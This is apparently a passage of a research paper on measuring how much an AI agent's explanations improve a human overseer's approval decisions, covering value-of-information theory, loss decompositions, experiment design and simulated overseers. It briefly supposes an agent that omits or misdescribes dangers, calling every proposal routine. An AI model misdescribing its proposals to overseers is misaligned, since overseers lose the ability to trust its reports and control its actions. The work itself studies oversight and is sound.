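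By Blackwell's theorem, information source A gives an ideal decision-maker at least as high an expected payoff as source B in every decision problem if and only if B is a garbling of A. This means that someone who sees only A's output could produce B's output from it, possibly with the help of random numbers. In the running example, the weaker automated check is a garbling of the stronger one. The stronger check flags 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of harmless ones, and the weaker one flags 40% and 10%. Randomly keeping 17 in 35 of the stronger check's flags, and randomly flagging 2 in 35 of the proposals it left unflagged, gives exactly the weaker check's rates. An ideal decision-maker therefore does at least as well with the stronger check under any payoff table.

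The theorem leaves many pairs of checks unranked. Suppose a third check flags 95% of harmful proposals and 40% of harmless ones. With the usual payoffs it is worth 3.6, slightly less than the stronger check's 3.9. If approving a harmful proposal lost 100 instead of 40, the third check would be worth 2.7 and the stronger check 0.3.

The proof of Proposition 1 shows that the inputs with the explanation and the inputs without it are garblings of each other. Let x stand for the inputs and the recommendation, and z for the explanation. Then

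p(x, z | s) = p(z | x, s) × p(x | s)

A fixed rule turns x into z, so p(z | x, s) is 1 for the explanation the rule yields and 0 for any other, whatever the state s. Someone who has only x can therefore reproduce the pair (x, z), so x is at least as good as the pair in every decision problem. Someone who has the pair can ignore z, which amounts to summing p(x, z | s) over z, so the pair is also at least as good as x. The two are therefore equally good.

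The argument requires p(z | x, s) to be the same in every state, but the explanation doesn't have to be predictable. The argument therefore also covers text that a language model generates partly at random, provided its only input is x.

A better method of explaining can't raise the upper bound on an explanation's value. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman describes this bound as a property of the task. Highlighting the important words in a document and summarising it in a paragraph have the same upper bound if the reader already has the document.

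It also follows that when an explanation of this kind improves real people's decisions, they were not making full use of the information they already had. Suppose the agent's complete records were already on the overseer's screen. An ideal overseer would get 6 with or without the explanation, so the real overseer could in principle have achieved the whole rise from 0.6 to 5.0 using the screen alone. Training, more time or a better layout might bring the same gain.

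Machine learning research describes the limited capacity of real readers in terms of *usable information*, the information that a predictor from a restricted class can extract from data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans but are encrypted, so someone who can't decrypt them learns nothing. Computation can therefore "create usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more cautiously, as making existing information easier to use without adding any. Under either description, an explanation can be valuable to a person even when it is worthless to an ideal reader.

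### When the overseer lacks the inputs

Overseers of AI agents often can't see the information an explanation is based on. In the setup script example, the prompt shows the command but not the code it runs, which the agent has read. The agent's explanation then depends on the true state through facts the overseer can't see, so p(z | x, s) varies with the state and Proposition 1 does not apply.

An explanation can help even an ideal overseer when the screen shows less than the records contain. Suppose the screen shows only whether the stronger automated check flagged the proposal, which supports a payoff of 3.9, and the records contain everything the check reveals. The records support a payoff of 6, so an explanation could add up to 2.1 for an ideal overseer. How much it adds depends on what it includes, so two explanations of the same action can have different ceilings, unlike two explanations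 of a document that the reader has.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of conversation in which a speaker chooses an explanation for its usefulness to a listener facing a decision. In one example, the listener would move to an area without drought only if droughts cause fires. Speakers tend to cite facts the listener doesn't know, even though the model doesn't require it, because those facts help the listener decide. An agent that explains a step to an overseer should likewise focus on what the overseer can't see and what could change their answer.

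The benchmark makes the strong assumption that an ideal overseer knows how explanations relate to true states, including how often the agent omits or misdescribes a danger. If an agent describes every proposal as routine, the ideal overseer ignores the description, refuses everything and gets 0, while an overseer who believes it gets −5. The reliability of a new agent's explanations may be unknown, which would make R(explanation) hard to establish.

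Often the overseer can open the records but doesn't have time to read thousands of lines. Proposition 1 still holds for an ideal overseer, who gets 6 with or without an explanation. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reader who can benefit from one.

The misinformed reader gets a noisier version of the signal on the screen, a garbling in Blackwell's sense. Suppose an overseer who skims the records notices signs of trouble in 40% of harmful proposals and 10% of harmless ones. These are the weaker check's rates, so what the overseer notices is worth nothing. If a clear summary raises the first rate to 80%, the same overseer can earn 3.9. The summary helps because it takes less effort to read than the records.

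The misoptimising reader has the right beliefs but does not always pick the best action. Guo and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. If the stronger check has not flagged a proposal, the probability of harm is 8.7% and approving is worth 5.65 on average. With moderate noise, the overseer might approve only 76% of the time and lose about 1.4 per proposal. An explanation can help them see that the agent's recommendation to approve is 91.3% likely to be right. In the paper's simple version, they follow the recommendation with that probability and otherwise choose as before, so they approve 98% of the time and lose about 0.1 per proposal.

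Most explanations can't help a reader who has no idea how the inputs relate to the outcome or how often the AI is right, because that reader has no basis for judging a recommendation or the reasons given for it. According to Guo and colleagues, such a reader would need direct information about the state, for example the probability that the recommendation is correct.

Real readers can also lose from accurate information even when they read it correctly. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that a more informative source is at least as good as a less informative one, but only for people who update by Bayes' rule. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that overreaction can make some information worse than none, even with only two actions. In the running example, a proposal that the weaker check doesn't flag still has a 22% probability of harm, so the overseer should refuse it. An overseer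 who overreacts to the missing flag and puts the probability at 15% will approve it. Their expected payoff is 0.63 × 10 − 0.18 × 40 = −0.9, compared with 0 if they ignored the check.

*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) finds that when people depart from Bayes' rule, the value of information to them reproduces Blackwell's ranking only if their updating rule belongs to a class that is essentially Bayesian. We therefore can't assume that a fuller explanation is better for a real overseer just because it is better for an ideal one.

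### Where the missing share goes

The overseer in the running example reaches 5.0 with the explanation, while perfect use of the agent's records would give 6. The missing 1.0 can be lost in three ways: the explanation may omit information, the overseer may not absorb what it contains, or they may absorb it and still choose the wrong action. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar split for charts, into information loss, belief loss and optimisation loss.

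Their worked example is a decision about whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Salting when it doesn't freeze loses 10 and failing to salt when it does loses 100, so salting is the better choice when the probability of frost is above 10/110, or about 9%. The expected low is 5°C every night, but the uncertainty of the forecast varies, so the probability of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each on a quarter of nights. With only the prior probability of about 8%, the best choice is never to salt, for an expected payoff of −7.96. A chart that shows the uncertainty lets an ideal reader salt on the two riskier kinds of night, which raises the payoff to −5.69. A chart that shows only the expected low is the same every night and leaves the payoff at −7.96, so its information loss is 100%.

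An ideal reader can sometimes infer what a display omits. In a bus-arrival experiment that Wu and colleagues re-analysed, every forecast had a different mean, so an ideal reader who knew the full set of forecasts could recover the whole distribution from the mean. A display of the mean alone therefore had no information loss, although few passengers could make that inference. The information loss can thus understate how much an omission worsens real people's decisions, and the rest of that effect is then counted as a failure to absorb information.

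To apply the split to the share, we need two more values. RE is the expected payoff of an ideal overseer who has the explanation and whatever the real overseer already knows. RB is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who gets only the beliefs that the real overseer states after reading the explanation. With VF as the value of perfect use of the agent's records,

1 − share = (VF − RE) / (VF − V0) + (RE − RB) / (VF − V0) + (RB − VE) / (VF − V0)

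The intermediate values cancel, so the three terms always add up to the missing share. Wu and colleagues divide by the value of information to an ideal reader, and they measure information loss relative to the best display in the experiment, so a fact that every display omits would not count as a loss. For an agent's explanations, we have to measure the loss relative to the records instead.

Suppose that an ideal overseer with the explanation would approve all harmless proposals and 35 of every 300 harmful ones. With the records they would approve only 25 of the 300, so the explanation omits the evidence against the other 10. The payoffs might then fall as follows:

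| Decision-maker | Expected payoff | Loss compared with the row above | Part of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with the agent's records | 6.0 | | |
| Ideal, with the explanation (RE) | 5.6 | 0.4, omitted | 0.07 |
| Ideal, with the overseer's stated beliefs (RB) | 5.3 | 0.3, not absorbed | 0.06 |
| The overseer (VE) | 5.0 | 0.3, wrong action | 0.06 |

The explanation recovers 0.81 of the expected value of perfect information, and the three losses make up the other 0.19. A better-written explanation with the same content might recover the 0.3 that the overseer failed to absorb, but recovering the 0.4 requires adding the missing evidence. Displaying the threshold next to the overseer's estimate might be enough to recover the last 0.3.

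### Telling the losses apart

Separating the last two losses requires asking overseers what they believe. Suppose an overseer states a probability of harm for each of 1,000 proposals before deciding, and the answers fall into three groups.

| Stated probability | Harmless | Harmful | Actually harmful | Overseer | Ideal decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 560 | 15 | 2.6% | approves | approves |
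| 15% | 70 | 10 | 12.5% | refuses | approves |
| 80% | 70 | 275 | 79.7% | refuses | refuses |

The ideal decision-maker sees only the stated probability but knows how often proposals in each group are harmful. They approve the middle group, because 12.5% is below the threshold, and gain 70 × 10 − 10 × 40 = 300 units, or 0.3 per proposal. They can't recover the 70 harmless proposals in the last group, because the overseer doesn't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

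Applying the 20% threshold to the overseer's stated probabilities also gives 5.3, because an overseer who thinks the risk is 15% should approve. The fault is therefore in the choice. If the overseer had stated 30% for the middle group, refusing would have been consistent with that belief. The ideal decision-maker would still find the 0.3, but the cause would be an exaggerated estimate, and reminding the overseer of the threshold would not help.

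If we record only approvals and refusals, the last two groups merge into one group of 140 harmless and 285 harmful proposals. The ideal decision-maker refuses all of them and gets 5.0, the same as the overseer. The whole 0.6 gap between that score and RE then appears to be information that the overseer did not absorb. Wu and colleagues warn that, with two possible actions, an ideal decision-maker who sees only the choices can't improve on anyone who already does better than the rational baseline. They recommend asking for beliefs, or at least offering more than two actions.

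Stated beliefs have problems too. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues re-analysed, people's stated probabilities led to worse results than their actual choices. In another, which Guo, Wu and colleagues re-analysed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), people did better when they stated probabilities than when they made yes-or-no predictions. We should therefore collect both stated probabilities and decisions. The 2024 paper also splits the loss differently for settings where a person must choose between their own judgement and the AI's recommendation. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases.

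Suppose an overseer and an agent disagree on 100 proposals and the agent is right about 70 of them. An overseer who sides with the agent 70 times has the right level of trust. But if they pick those 70 cases at random, they will be wrong about 42 proposals on average, wrongly following the agent in 21 and wrongly overruling it in another 21. This loss is all discrimination loss. An explanation that only makes the agent seem more trustworthy doesn't help the overseer tell when the agent is right. If it persuades them to side with the agent every time, they will still be wrong about 30 proposals, and the loss is then all reliance loss.

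It is also possible to measure how much useful information a person's decisions still leave unused, without asking for beliefs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the agent-complementary information value of a signal x, where the agent may be a person or an AI system:

ACIV(x; decisions) = R(x and decisions) − R(decisions)

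The value of x relative to someone's decisions is the most that x could add to what those decisions already reflect. In the running example, the records have a value of 5.4 relative to the unaided decisions and 1.0 relative to the decisions made with the explanation. The explanation still has a value of 0.6 relative to the decisions made with it, which is the sum of the two losses on the overseer's side.

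A large value means the person could in theory do better by using the signal. A small one is ambiguous, because the signal may have nothing to do with the outcome or the person may already be using it. We can distinguish these cases by computing what the signal is worth on its own, R(x) − R(nothing). The method assumes that any information people use shows up in their decisions, which is not always true when there are only two actions. An overseer who learns that a risk is 12.5% and refuses out of caution makes the same choice as one who learned nothing.

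Swapping the roles gives the value of the overseer's decisions to someone who already has the records. In the running example, this value is zero because the ideal decision-maker would make the same choices from the records alone. For the overseer whose colleague knew about a fault that the records did not show, it could be as high as 0.5. When we ask a person to decide because they may know something the AI does not, we are relying on this value being above zero.

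The 2025 paper also defines the value of a single observation, which in the running example is one particular set of records. Assume that the unaided overseer approves 30% of harmful proposals, whether or not the records reveal the harm. Records that show harm are then worth 0.3 × 40 = 12 units, because without them the overseer would approve 30% of these proposals and lose 40 units on each. Records that look clean are worth about 2.9 units, mostly from harmless proposals that the overseer would otherwise have refused. Clean records are more common, but over 1,000 proposals they add 2,100 units, compared with 3,300 for records that show harm.

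Guo, Wu and colleagues use these single-case values to build explanations. SHAP, a widely used method, scores each input by how far it moved the AI's prediction. Their variant instead scores each input by how much it contributes to the value the prediction adds to the person's own judgement. An input that strongly influenced the AI gets a low score if the person has already taken it into account.

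## Estimating the share in an experiment

The approval rates in the running example are invented. Measuring them for real overseers requires a randomised experiment, in which the experimenter chooses at random which overseers see the explanation and scores each decision using the payoff table.

### Fixing the decision problem

Before recruiting anyone, the experimenters fix the actions, the possible states, the rate of harm and the payoffs. They also need proposals whose true state they know, such as old proposals that engineers have since investigated or harmful ones they write themselves.

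The participants need to know the decision problem too. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if a rational agent with the same information could have worked out the best decision. If participants have to guess the rate of harm or how bad an error is, they will solve slightly different problems, and the experimenters can't tell whether someone misread the explanation or had a different idea of the task. Hullman and her colleagues found that of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's choices, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

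Experimenters should pay participants by the same rule they use to score them. Suppose they pay a fixed bonus for each correct decision but compute the share with the payoffs of 10 and −40. The bonus implies a threshold of 50%, so a participant who puts the probability of harm at 35% should approve. Under the payoff table, that approval has an expected value of 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 40 = −7.5. The experimenters would then count a sensible response to the bonus as a mistake. They can avoid this by giving participants a starting balance that rises by 10 points or falls by 40.

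Hullman, Kale and Hartline allow one exception, in which experimenters ask for probabilities instead of decisions and pay by a proper scoring rule, which pays most on average for an honest answer. The experimenters can then work out which action each stated probability would justify under a different payoff table. But the experiments in the previous section showed that people's stated probabilities and choices often disagree, so this doesn't replace asking for decisions.

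### Who sees what

The experimenters assign each overseer to one of up to four groups, or arms, at random, and show all arms the same kinds of proposals:

| Arm | What the overseer sees | Approves harmless | Approves harmful | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | the ordinary approval screen | 60% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Dummy explanation | the screen and a text with no information about the proposal | 60% | 20% | 1.8 |
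| Explanation | the screen and the agent's explanation | 80% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Full information | the complete records and as much time as the overseer wants | 93% | 8% | 5.5 |

The dummy explanation separates the effect of what an explanation contains from the effect of having something to read. In the table, a meaningless paragraph makes overseers slow down and catch a few more harmful proposals, which is worth 1.2 units. The explanation recovers 0.69 of the gap, of which 0.19 comes from the pause and 0.50 from the content. In a study of fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, highlighting random words had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for highlighting the words that mattered to the model.

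A dummy explanation must be uninformative but not misleading. The agent's explanation of some other proposal would be a poor choice, because an overseer who believed it would do worse than with no explanation, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. A general description of how the agent works, about as long as the real explanation, is safer.

An experiment should randomly assign people, rather than single decisions, to arms. Someone who has read ten explanations may have learned what a harmful proposal looks like, and will then judge the eleventh proposal better even without an explanation. That raises V0 and makes the benefit of explanations look smaller than it is. But when each person stays in one arm, the arms also differ in who is in them. Guo and colleagues note that analysts usually need a statistical model, such as a regression, to separate the effect of the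 explanation from individual differences and the order of the trials.

The full-information arm measures VF only in the sense of what these overseers would decide after unlimited study. For the other meanings of VF, the experimenters need to calculate it instead of using a fourth group of people.

### The estimate and its interval

To estimate the share, we replace V0 with the average payoff without the explanation and VE with the average payoff with it. We have to average before dividing. The share for an individual decision is undefined when the unaided overseer already made the right choice, because the gap we would divide by is zero.

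Suppose each arm makes 200 decisions on randomly drawn proposals and the average payoffs equal their expected values, so the estimated share is 0.69. We treat VF as known because the payoffs and the rate of harm determine its value, 7. The standard deviation of payoffs across decisions is 13.6 without the explanation and 7.4 with it, so the average payoffs have standard errors of 0.96 and 0.52.

The delta method turns these into an uncertainty for the ratio by treating it as a straight line near the estimate:

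Var(share) ≈ [Var(VE) + (1 − share)² × Var(V0)] / (VF − V0)²

where Var(VE) and Var(V0) are the squared standard errors of the averages. The result is (0.275 + 0.098 × 0.928) / 40.96 = 0.0089, a standard error of 0.094, and a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.87. With 400 decisions, the experiment can tell a useful explanation from a useless one, but can't tell one that recovers half the gap from one that recovers four fifths.

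The delta method always gives a symmetric interval, although the uncertainty of a ratio usually isn't symmetric. Fieller's method avoids dividing by the estimated gap. It uses the fact that VE − s × VF − (1 − s) × V0 is zero when s is the true share. The interval contains every s for which the estimate of this expression is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. In the example, it runs from 0.46 to 0.85, slightly lower than the delta method's interval.

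With the bootstrap, the analyst can compute an interval without a formula. The analyst draws 200 decisions with replacement from each arm, computes the share, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Guo and colleagues compute their intervals with 1,000 resamples. When the gap is large compared with its standard error, the bootstrap gives about the same limits as Fieller's method.

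All three calculations above assume that the 200 decisions are independent. They aren't if ten people make 20 decisions each, because one person's carelessness affects all 20 of their decisions. If the correlation between the payoffs of one person's decisions is 0.1, the variances are 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large and the interval widens to about 0.37 to 1.00. The bootstrap should therefore resample people rather than individual decisions.

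Giving every arm exactly 60 harmful and 140 harmless proposals removes the chance variation in how many harmful ones each arm gets. This narrows the interval for independent decisions to about 0.54 to 0.83 without requiring more decisions. Estimating VF from a fourth, full-information arm widens the interval. With 200 decisions in that arm and a VF of 5.5, the share is 0.90, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.20.

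### When the gap is small

Suppose instead that the overseers are experts who approve 97% of harmless and 2% of harmful proposals without help. Their unaided value is 6.55, so the gap is only 0.45. An explanation that raises their value to 6.775 recovers half of that gap. With 200 decisions in each arm, the standard error of the unaided average is 0.42, nearly as large as the gap.

The delta method then gives an interval from −1.4 to 2.4. Fieller's method can't rule out any share, because the data are compatible with a gap of zero. Its result reflects the uncertainty better. In the bootstrap, about one resample in seven has a negative gap, which reverses the sign of the share, and others have a gap so close to zero that the share is in the hundreds.

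The gain in payoff units still has an ordinary interval, here about −0.9 to 1.3 units per proposal. This interval is worth reporting because it bounds how much these experts could gain from the explanation, whatever the share is.

Experimenters waste less effort if they learn beforehand that the gap is small. Guo and colleagues suggest first running a sample of participants without explanations to see how much value their decisions leave unused. The final estimate should not include these pilot data. If experimenters keep only the tasks on which unaided participants did badly and compute V0 from the same data, they will have selected partly for bad luck, so V0 will be too low and the share too high.

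### Pooling several decision problems

An explanation method usually has to work on more than one kind of decision, and a plain average of the shares ignores the size of the gaps. For example, a method might recover 90 of 100 units on one decision problem and 0 of 1 unit on another.

| Decision problem | Gap | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Small | 1 | 0 | 0 |
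| Ratio of sums | 101 | 90 | 0.89 |
| Mean of ratios | | | 0.45 |

The ratio of sums equals the average of the shares weighted by their gaps. The mean of ratios describes the method's performance on a typical decision problem, but it is much noisier. If measurement error turns the gain of 0 on the small problem into −2, its share becomes −2 and the mean drops from 0.45 to −0.55, while the ratio of sums only moves from 0.89 to 0.87. A median is more robust than the mean, but it also ignores how much each problem matters. We would use the ratio of sums as the main figure and show each problem's gap and gain next to it, because one large problem can dominate the total and hide a failure on all the others.

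The sums should also weight each decision by how often it comes up. If the small problem comes up 200 times as often as the large one, the weighted gaps are 200 and 100, the recovered value is still 90, and the ratio of sums falls to 90/300 = 0.30.

Expected utility is a poor common unit for a risk-averse organisation. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* recommends certainty equivalents instead. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the decision-maker would accept in its place. If the whole organisation shares a linear or exponential utility function, and one department's payoffs are independent of the rest, the department and headquarters will calculate the same rise in the certainty equivalent from information. Their figures for the rise in expected utility will generally differ unless utility is linear.

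If the aim is to predict how the method will do on decision problems outside the experiment, the bootstrap has to resample the problems as well as the participants, because both are samples. Two problems give very little evidence about a third, however many participants work on them.

### Rare harms

The running example is easy to study because 30% of its proposals are harmful. Suppose instead that one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and approving it loses 5,000 units, while approving a harmless one still gains 10. Unaided overseers approve 99% of harmless proposals and 80% of harmful ones. With the explanation, they approve 97% of harmless proposals and 30% of harmful ones. The expected value per proposal is 5.89 units unaided, 8.19 with the explanation and 9.99 with full information, so the share is 0.56.

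An experiment that draws 2,000 proposals at random for each arm will include about two harmful ones per arm, and about one arm in seven will have none. The standard error of the unaided average is 3.2, compared with a gap of 4.1. The experiment gives a very precise estimate of how overseers treat harmless proposals but almost no information about their decisions on harmful ones, which matter most.

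The remedy is to sample by type of case. The experimenters show each arm 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful proposals, take the average payoff for each type, and put the real rates back in afterwards:

V = 0.999 × mean payoff on harmless proposals + 0.001 × mean payoff on harmful proposals

With the same number of decisions, the 95% interval for the share is now 0.52 to 0.61. The real rate of harm has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's history, and it may be uncertain too. This uncertainty matters little in the original running example, where the share only rises from 0.67 to 0.71 as the rate of harm goes from 25% to 35%.

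The weakness of the method is that people may behave differently when harm is common, for two reasons, of which only the first is easy to correct. The first is that an ideal overseer who knows that half of the proposals are harmful, and that each harmful approval loses 5,000, should refuse nearly everything. The experimenters can correct for this by multiplying the payoffs in the session by the weights they use in the analysis. Approving a harmless proposal then earns 0.999/0.5 × 10, or about 20, and approving a harmful one loses 0.001/0.5 × 5,000 = 10. An ideal overseer would approve the same proposals under these payoffs as in deployment, because the new payoffs offset the higher rate of harm.

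The other reason is that overseers may pay less attention when problems are rare, and changing the payoff table doesn't correct for this. Overseers keep looking when they find a problem in every other proposal, but may stop if they haven't seen one for weeks. Suppose that at the real rate of harmful proposals, overseers would approve 95% of them without the explanation and 60% with it. The share would then be 0.32, and the reweighted estimate of 0.56 would be wrong despite its narrow interval.

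Experimenters can test for this by running the same study at several rates of harm, say 50%, 10% and 2%, and checking whether the approval rates change. Low rates require many decisions, since collecting 1,000 decisions on harmful proposals at a rate of 2% takes 50,000 decisions in total. Alternatively, experimenters can plant a few harmful proposals in people's normal work, which keeps the setting realistic but produces few observations per person.

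### Estimating the full-information value

If full information means the true state, VF can be calculated directly from the payoffs and the rate of harm. If it means everything the agent knows, the experimenters have to estimate how much an ideal overseer could earn using the agent's records. In the running example, that amount is 6.

The obvious method is to group proposals with identical records, count how many in each group were harmful, pick the better action for each group and average the payoffs. This works when the record is a single automated check that either flags a proposal or doesn't, but it fails for long logs because no two are the same. Each group then contains a single proposal, its measured rate of harm is either 0% or 100%, and the ideal overseer appears to know the state of every proposal and earns 7 instead of 6. The same would happen if we replaced the logs with random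 serial numbers, which carry no information about harm. A flexible benchmark overfits because it uses the same outcomes to choose the actions and to score them. The inflated VF would lower the explanation's share from 0.81 to 0.69.

Guo and colleagues solve this by coarsening, which means sorting similar records into clusters and letting the ideal overseer see only the cluster. Their algorithm works as follows:

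1. Split the recorded cases at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose a range of cluster numbers to try, for example 10 to 200 for the explanations and 50 to 500 for the records, and a tolerance for overfitting, such as 0.01.
3. Sort the explanations into clusters.
4. Take all cases that share an explanation cluster and an AI prediction, and sort their records into smaller clusters.
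5. In the training set, compute how often each state occurs in each record cluster.
6. Let the ideal overseer choose the best action for each cluster from these frequencies, and score the choices on the training set, on the test set and on all cases together.
7. Discard the clustering if the training score exceeds the test score by the tolerance or more.
8. Repeat for every combination of cluster numbers and keep the surviving clustering with the highest score on all cases.

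Because the clusters in step 4 are nested, a proposal's record cluster determines its explanation cluster and the AI's prediction. This keeps the records at least as informative as the explanation, as they must be when the explanation comes from the records alone. Without nesting, clustering the records coarsely and the explanations finely could make the explanation look more informative than the records.

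In the running example, two clusters would be enough if one held the 275 proposals whose logs reveal harm and the other held the 700 harmless proposals and the 25 remaining harmful ones. The rate of harm in the second cluster is 3.4%, so the ideal overseer approves all of it and earns 6 per proposal. A clustering by file type might mix harmful and harmless proposals and yield much less.

The estimated share can be too high or too low. Clustering discards information, which makes VF too low and the share too high. Picking the best of many clusterings by a score that includes the training cases makes VF somewhat too high. The tolerance depends on the range of payoffs. Guo and colleagues use 0.01 for payoffs from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.5 for the running example's payoffs of −40 to 10.

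They also warn that if the benchmark uses the coarsened records, the participants should see those records too. Otherwise the participants may know more than the ideal overseer and exceed the supposed upper bound. This is hard to follow in practice because it's not clear how one would show a person a cluster of logs instead of a log.

### What health economics offers

Health economists routinely estimate the EVPI to judge whether more research on a treatment is worth its cost. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a report for the professional society ISPOR, describes the standard Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the payoff of each action, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. Averaging each action's payoffs and taking the highest average gives the value of the best uninformed choice. Averaging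 the highest payoff from each draw gives the value with perfect information, and the EVPI is this second value minus the first.

This method is more elaborate than the running example needs, but it also works when a harmful change can cause dozens of different kinds of damage. Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, checks the method on a case with a known answer. A new treatment has an uncertain effect and an uncertain cost, and its net benefit averages 1 unit more than that of no treatment. The exact EVPI is 0.480, and the method estimates it as 0.476 from 10,000 draws.

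The partial EVPI is the value of learning one uncertain quantity exactly while the rest stay uncertain. An explanation that informs the overseer about that quantity alone can't be worth more than this. In Jackson's example, learning the treatment's effect is worth 0.08 and learning its cost is worth 0.39, so an explanation of the effect could recover at most about a sixth of the total EVPI.

The direct way to compute the partial EVPI uses two nested loops. The outer loop draws a value for the quantity of interest. For each value, the inner loop draws many values of everything else, averages each action's payoffs and picks the best action. With too few inner draws, the estimate is biased because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. The benchmark overfits on unique logs for the same reason. With enough draws, the calculation can be very slow. *Estimating the Expected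 Value of Sample Information* (Strong, Oakley and colleagues, 2015) cites published analyses in which a similar nested calculation for sample data would have taken 7.5 and 37.5 days.

Their alternative replaces the inner loop with a regression. Each simulated payoff equals the expected payoff given the data, plus an error that averages zero. A smooth curve fitted to each action's payoffs therefore estimates its expected payoff given the data, so a single set of draws is enough. The analyst takes the highest fitted value in each draw, averages these values across draws, and subtracts the expected payoff of the best action chosen without the data.

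The same regression works on the agent's records. A company can regress the payoff of approving each past proposal, 10 or −40, on a few features of the proposal's records, such as the number of failed tests and whether the change touches payment data. The fitted value estimates what approving is worth given the records, and the ideal overseer approves whenever it is positive. The smooth curve replaces the clusters, because each estimate uses information from similar cases. But a health economist can generate as many draws as computing time allows, whereas a company has a limited number of past proposals, so it should score the rule on proposals that weren't used to fit the regression.

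### Simulated overseers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the people with models. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict the correct answer from what a participant would see, including the explanation, and then test it on new cases. If the model can't learn to answer correctly with an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and there is little point in showing it to people.

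They compared their models with human participants on three tasks. In one, the task was to judge whether a prediction would rise if a particular input rose. With LIME, a method that approximates the AI with a simpler model around each case, a model trained on 16 examples got 94.5% right, compared with 55.6% without an explanation. People who had practised on 15 examples got 69.4% right with LIME and 48.6% without an explanation. Both did best with LIME, so the simulation correctly identified the explanation that helped people most.

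The model's accuracy would have been a bad estimate of the share that people recover. If we count each right answer as one unit and treat perfect accuracy as full information, the share is 0.88 for the model and 0.40 for the people. Chen and colleagues say that their model's accuracy does not indicate how useful an explanation is to a human, and that small differences between explanations may not carry over to people. Their model measures how much information the explanation contains, so it stands in for the ideal overseer rather than the real one.

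Language models seem closer to real overseers because they read the same text and can play a role. Guo and colleagues used one, Qwen3-14B, to simulate the human decisions in one of their demonstrations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for such substitutions. In a replication of 156 experiments, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. Simulated effects tend to be too large and simulated answers too similar, so a simulated experiment may produce a high share with a narrow interval for an explanation that does not help people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of human results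 while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects, which the share depends on.

Even a simulation that is nearly always right can mislead if its errors differ between the arms. Hullman, Broska and colleagues cite a demonstration in which simulated labels were 90% accurate, yet the estimated effect was off by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A language model probably reads a long explanation more carefully than a person does. If it earned 0.8 unaided, close to the human overseers' 0.6, but 6.2 with the explanation, compared with their 5.0, the estimated share would be 0.87 instead of 0.69.

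Simulated participants don't get tired. This is a defect in studies of overseers, though some researchers count it as an advantage. An experiment on approval prompts has to find out, in large part, how people decide on the fiftieth prompt of the day, and we can't learn that from a model that reads every prompt afresh.

Simulations are more useful before the human experiment, when they can help find confusing instructions or choose which explanations to test. For example, *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants' reasoning to check whether different groups understand a question the same way.

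They can also add precision to a human experiment through what Hullman, Broska and colleagues call statistical calibration. People and the model decide on the same small set of proposals, and the model alone decides on a much larger set. For each arm,

V = mean simulated payoff on the large set + mean of (human payoff − simulated payoff) on the shared set

Suppose the model's average payoff with the explanation is 6.2 on 2,000 proposals. On 200 proposals that people also decide, the model averages 6.1 and people average 5.0, so the corrected estimate of people's average payoff is 6.2 − (6.1 − 5.0) = 5.1. The correction removes the model's bias if the 200 proposals are a random sample of the same population. The corrected estimate is more precise than the human average alone only if the model's decisions closely match people's from case to case. Otherwise the differences are as noisy as the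 human payoffs, and the 2,000 simulated decisions add almost nothing to the 200 real ones.

None of this applies when the overseer in deployment is a language model, for example when a company has a weaker model check a stronger agent's proposals. The experiment then tests the actual overseer, and a full-information arm requires only the computing time to read the records.

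## What published experiments show about the share

None of the experiments below reports the share that an AI's explanation to its overseer recovers. Guo and colleagues suggest expressing the gain in people's decisions as a proportion of what an ideal reader could gain, but they report only the gains. Most other researchers compare decisions with and without help, and leave out what the same people would decide with full information. Any share given below is therefore calculated from published figures, which is possible only where the values of the decisions without help, with help and with full information are all known. If the payoff is accuracy and full information means knowing the right answer, the value with full information is 1.

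The approval-prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to an agent asking for permission. The approval rates given earlier imply that the researchers' display of the evidence recovered 0.39 of the gap between the conventional prompt and perfect decisions, if both errors lose the same amount. With the running example's payoffs of 10 and −40, it recovered 0.51, because it mainly prevented the error that loses more. Both calculations are rough because the groups were small. The display also presents evidence about a request rather than the agent's own account of it.

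### Readers who already have the text

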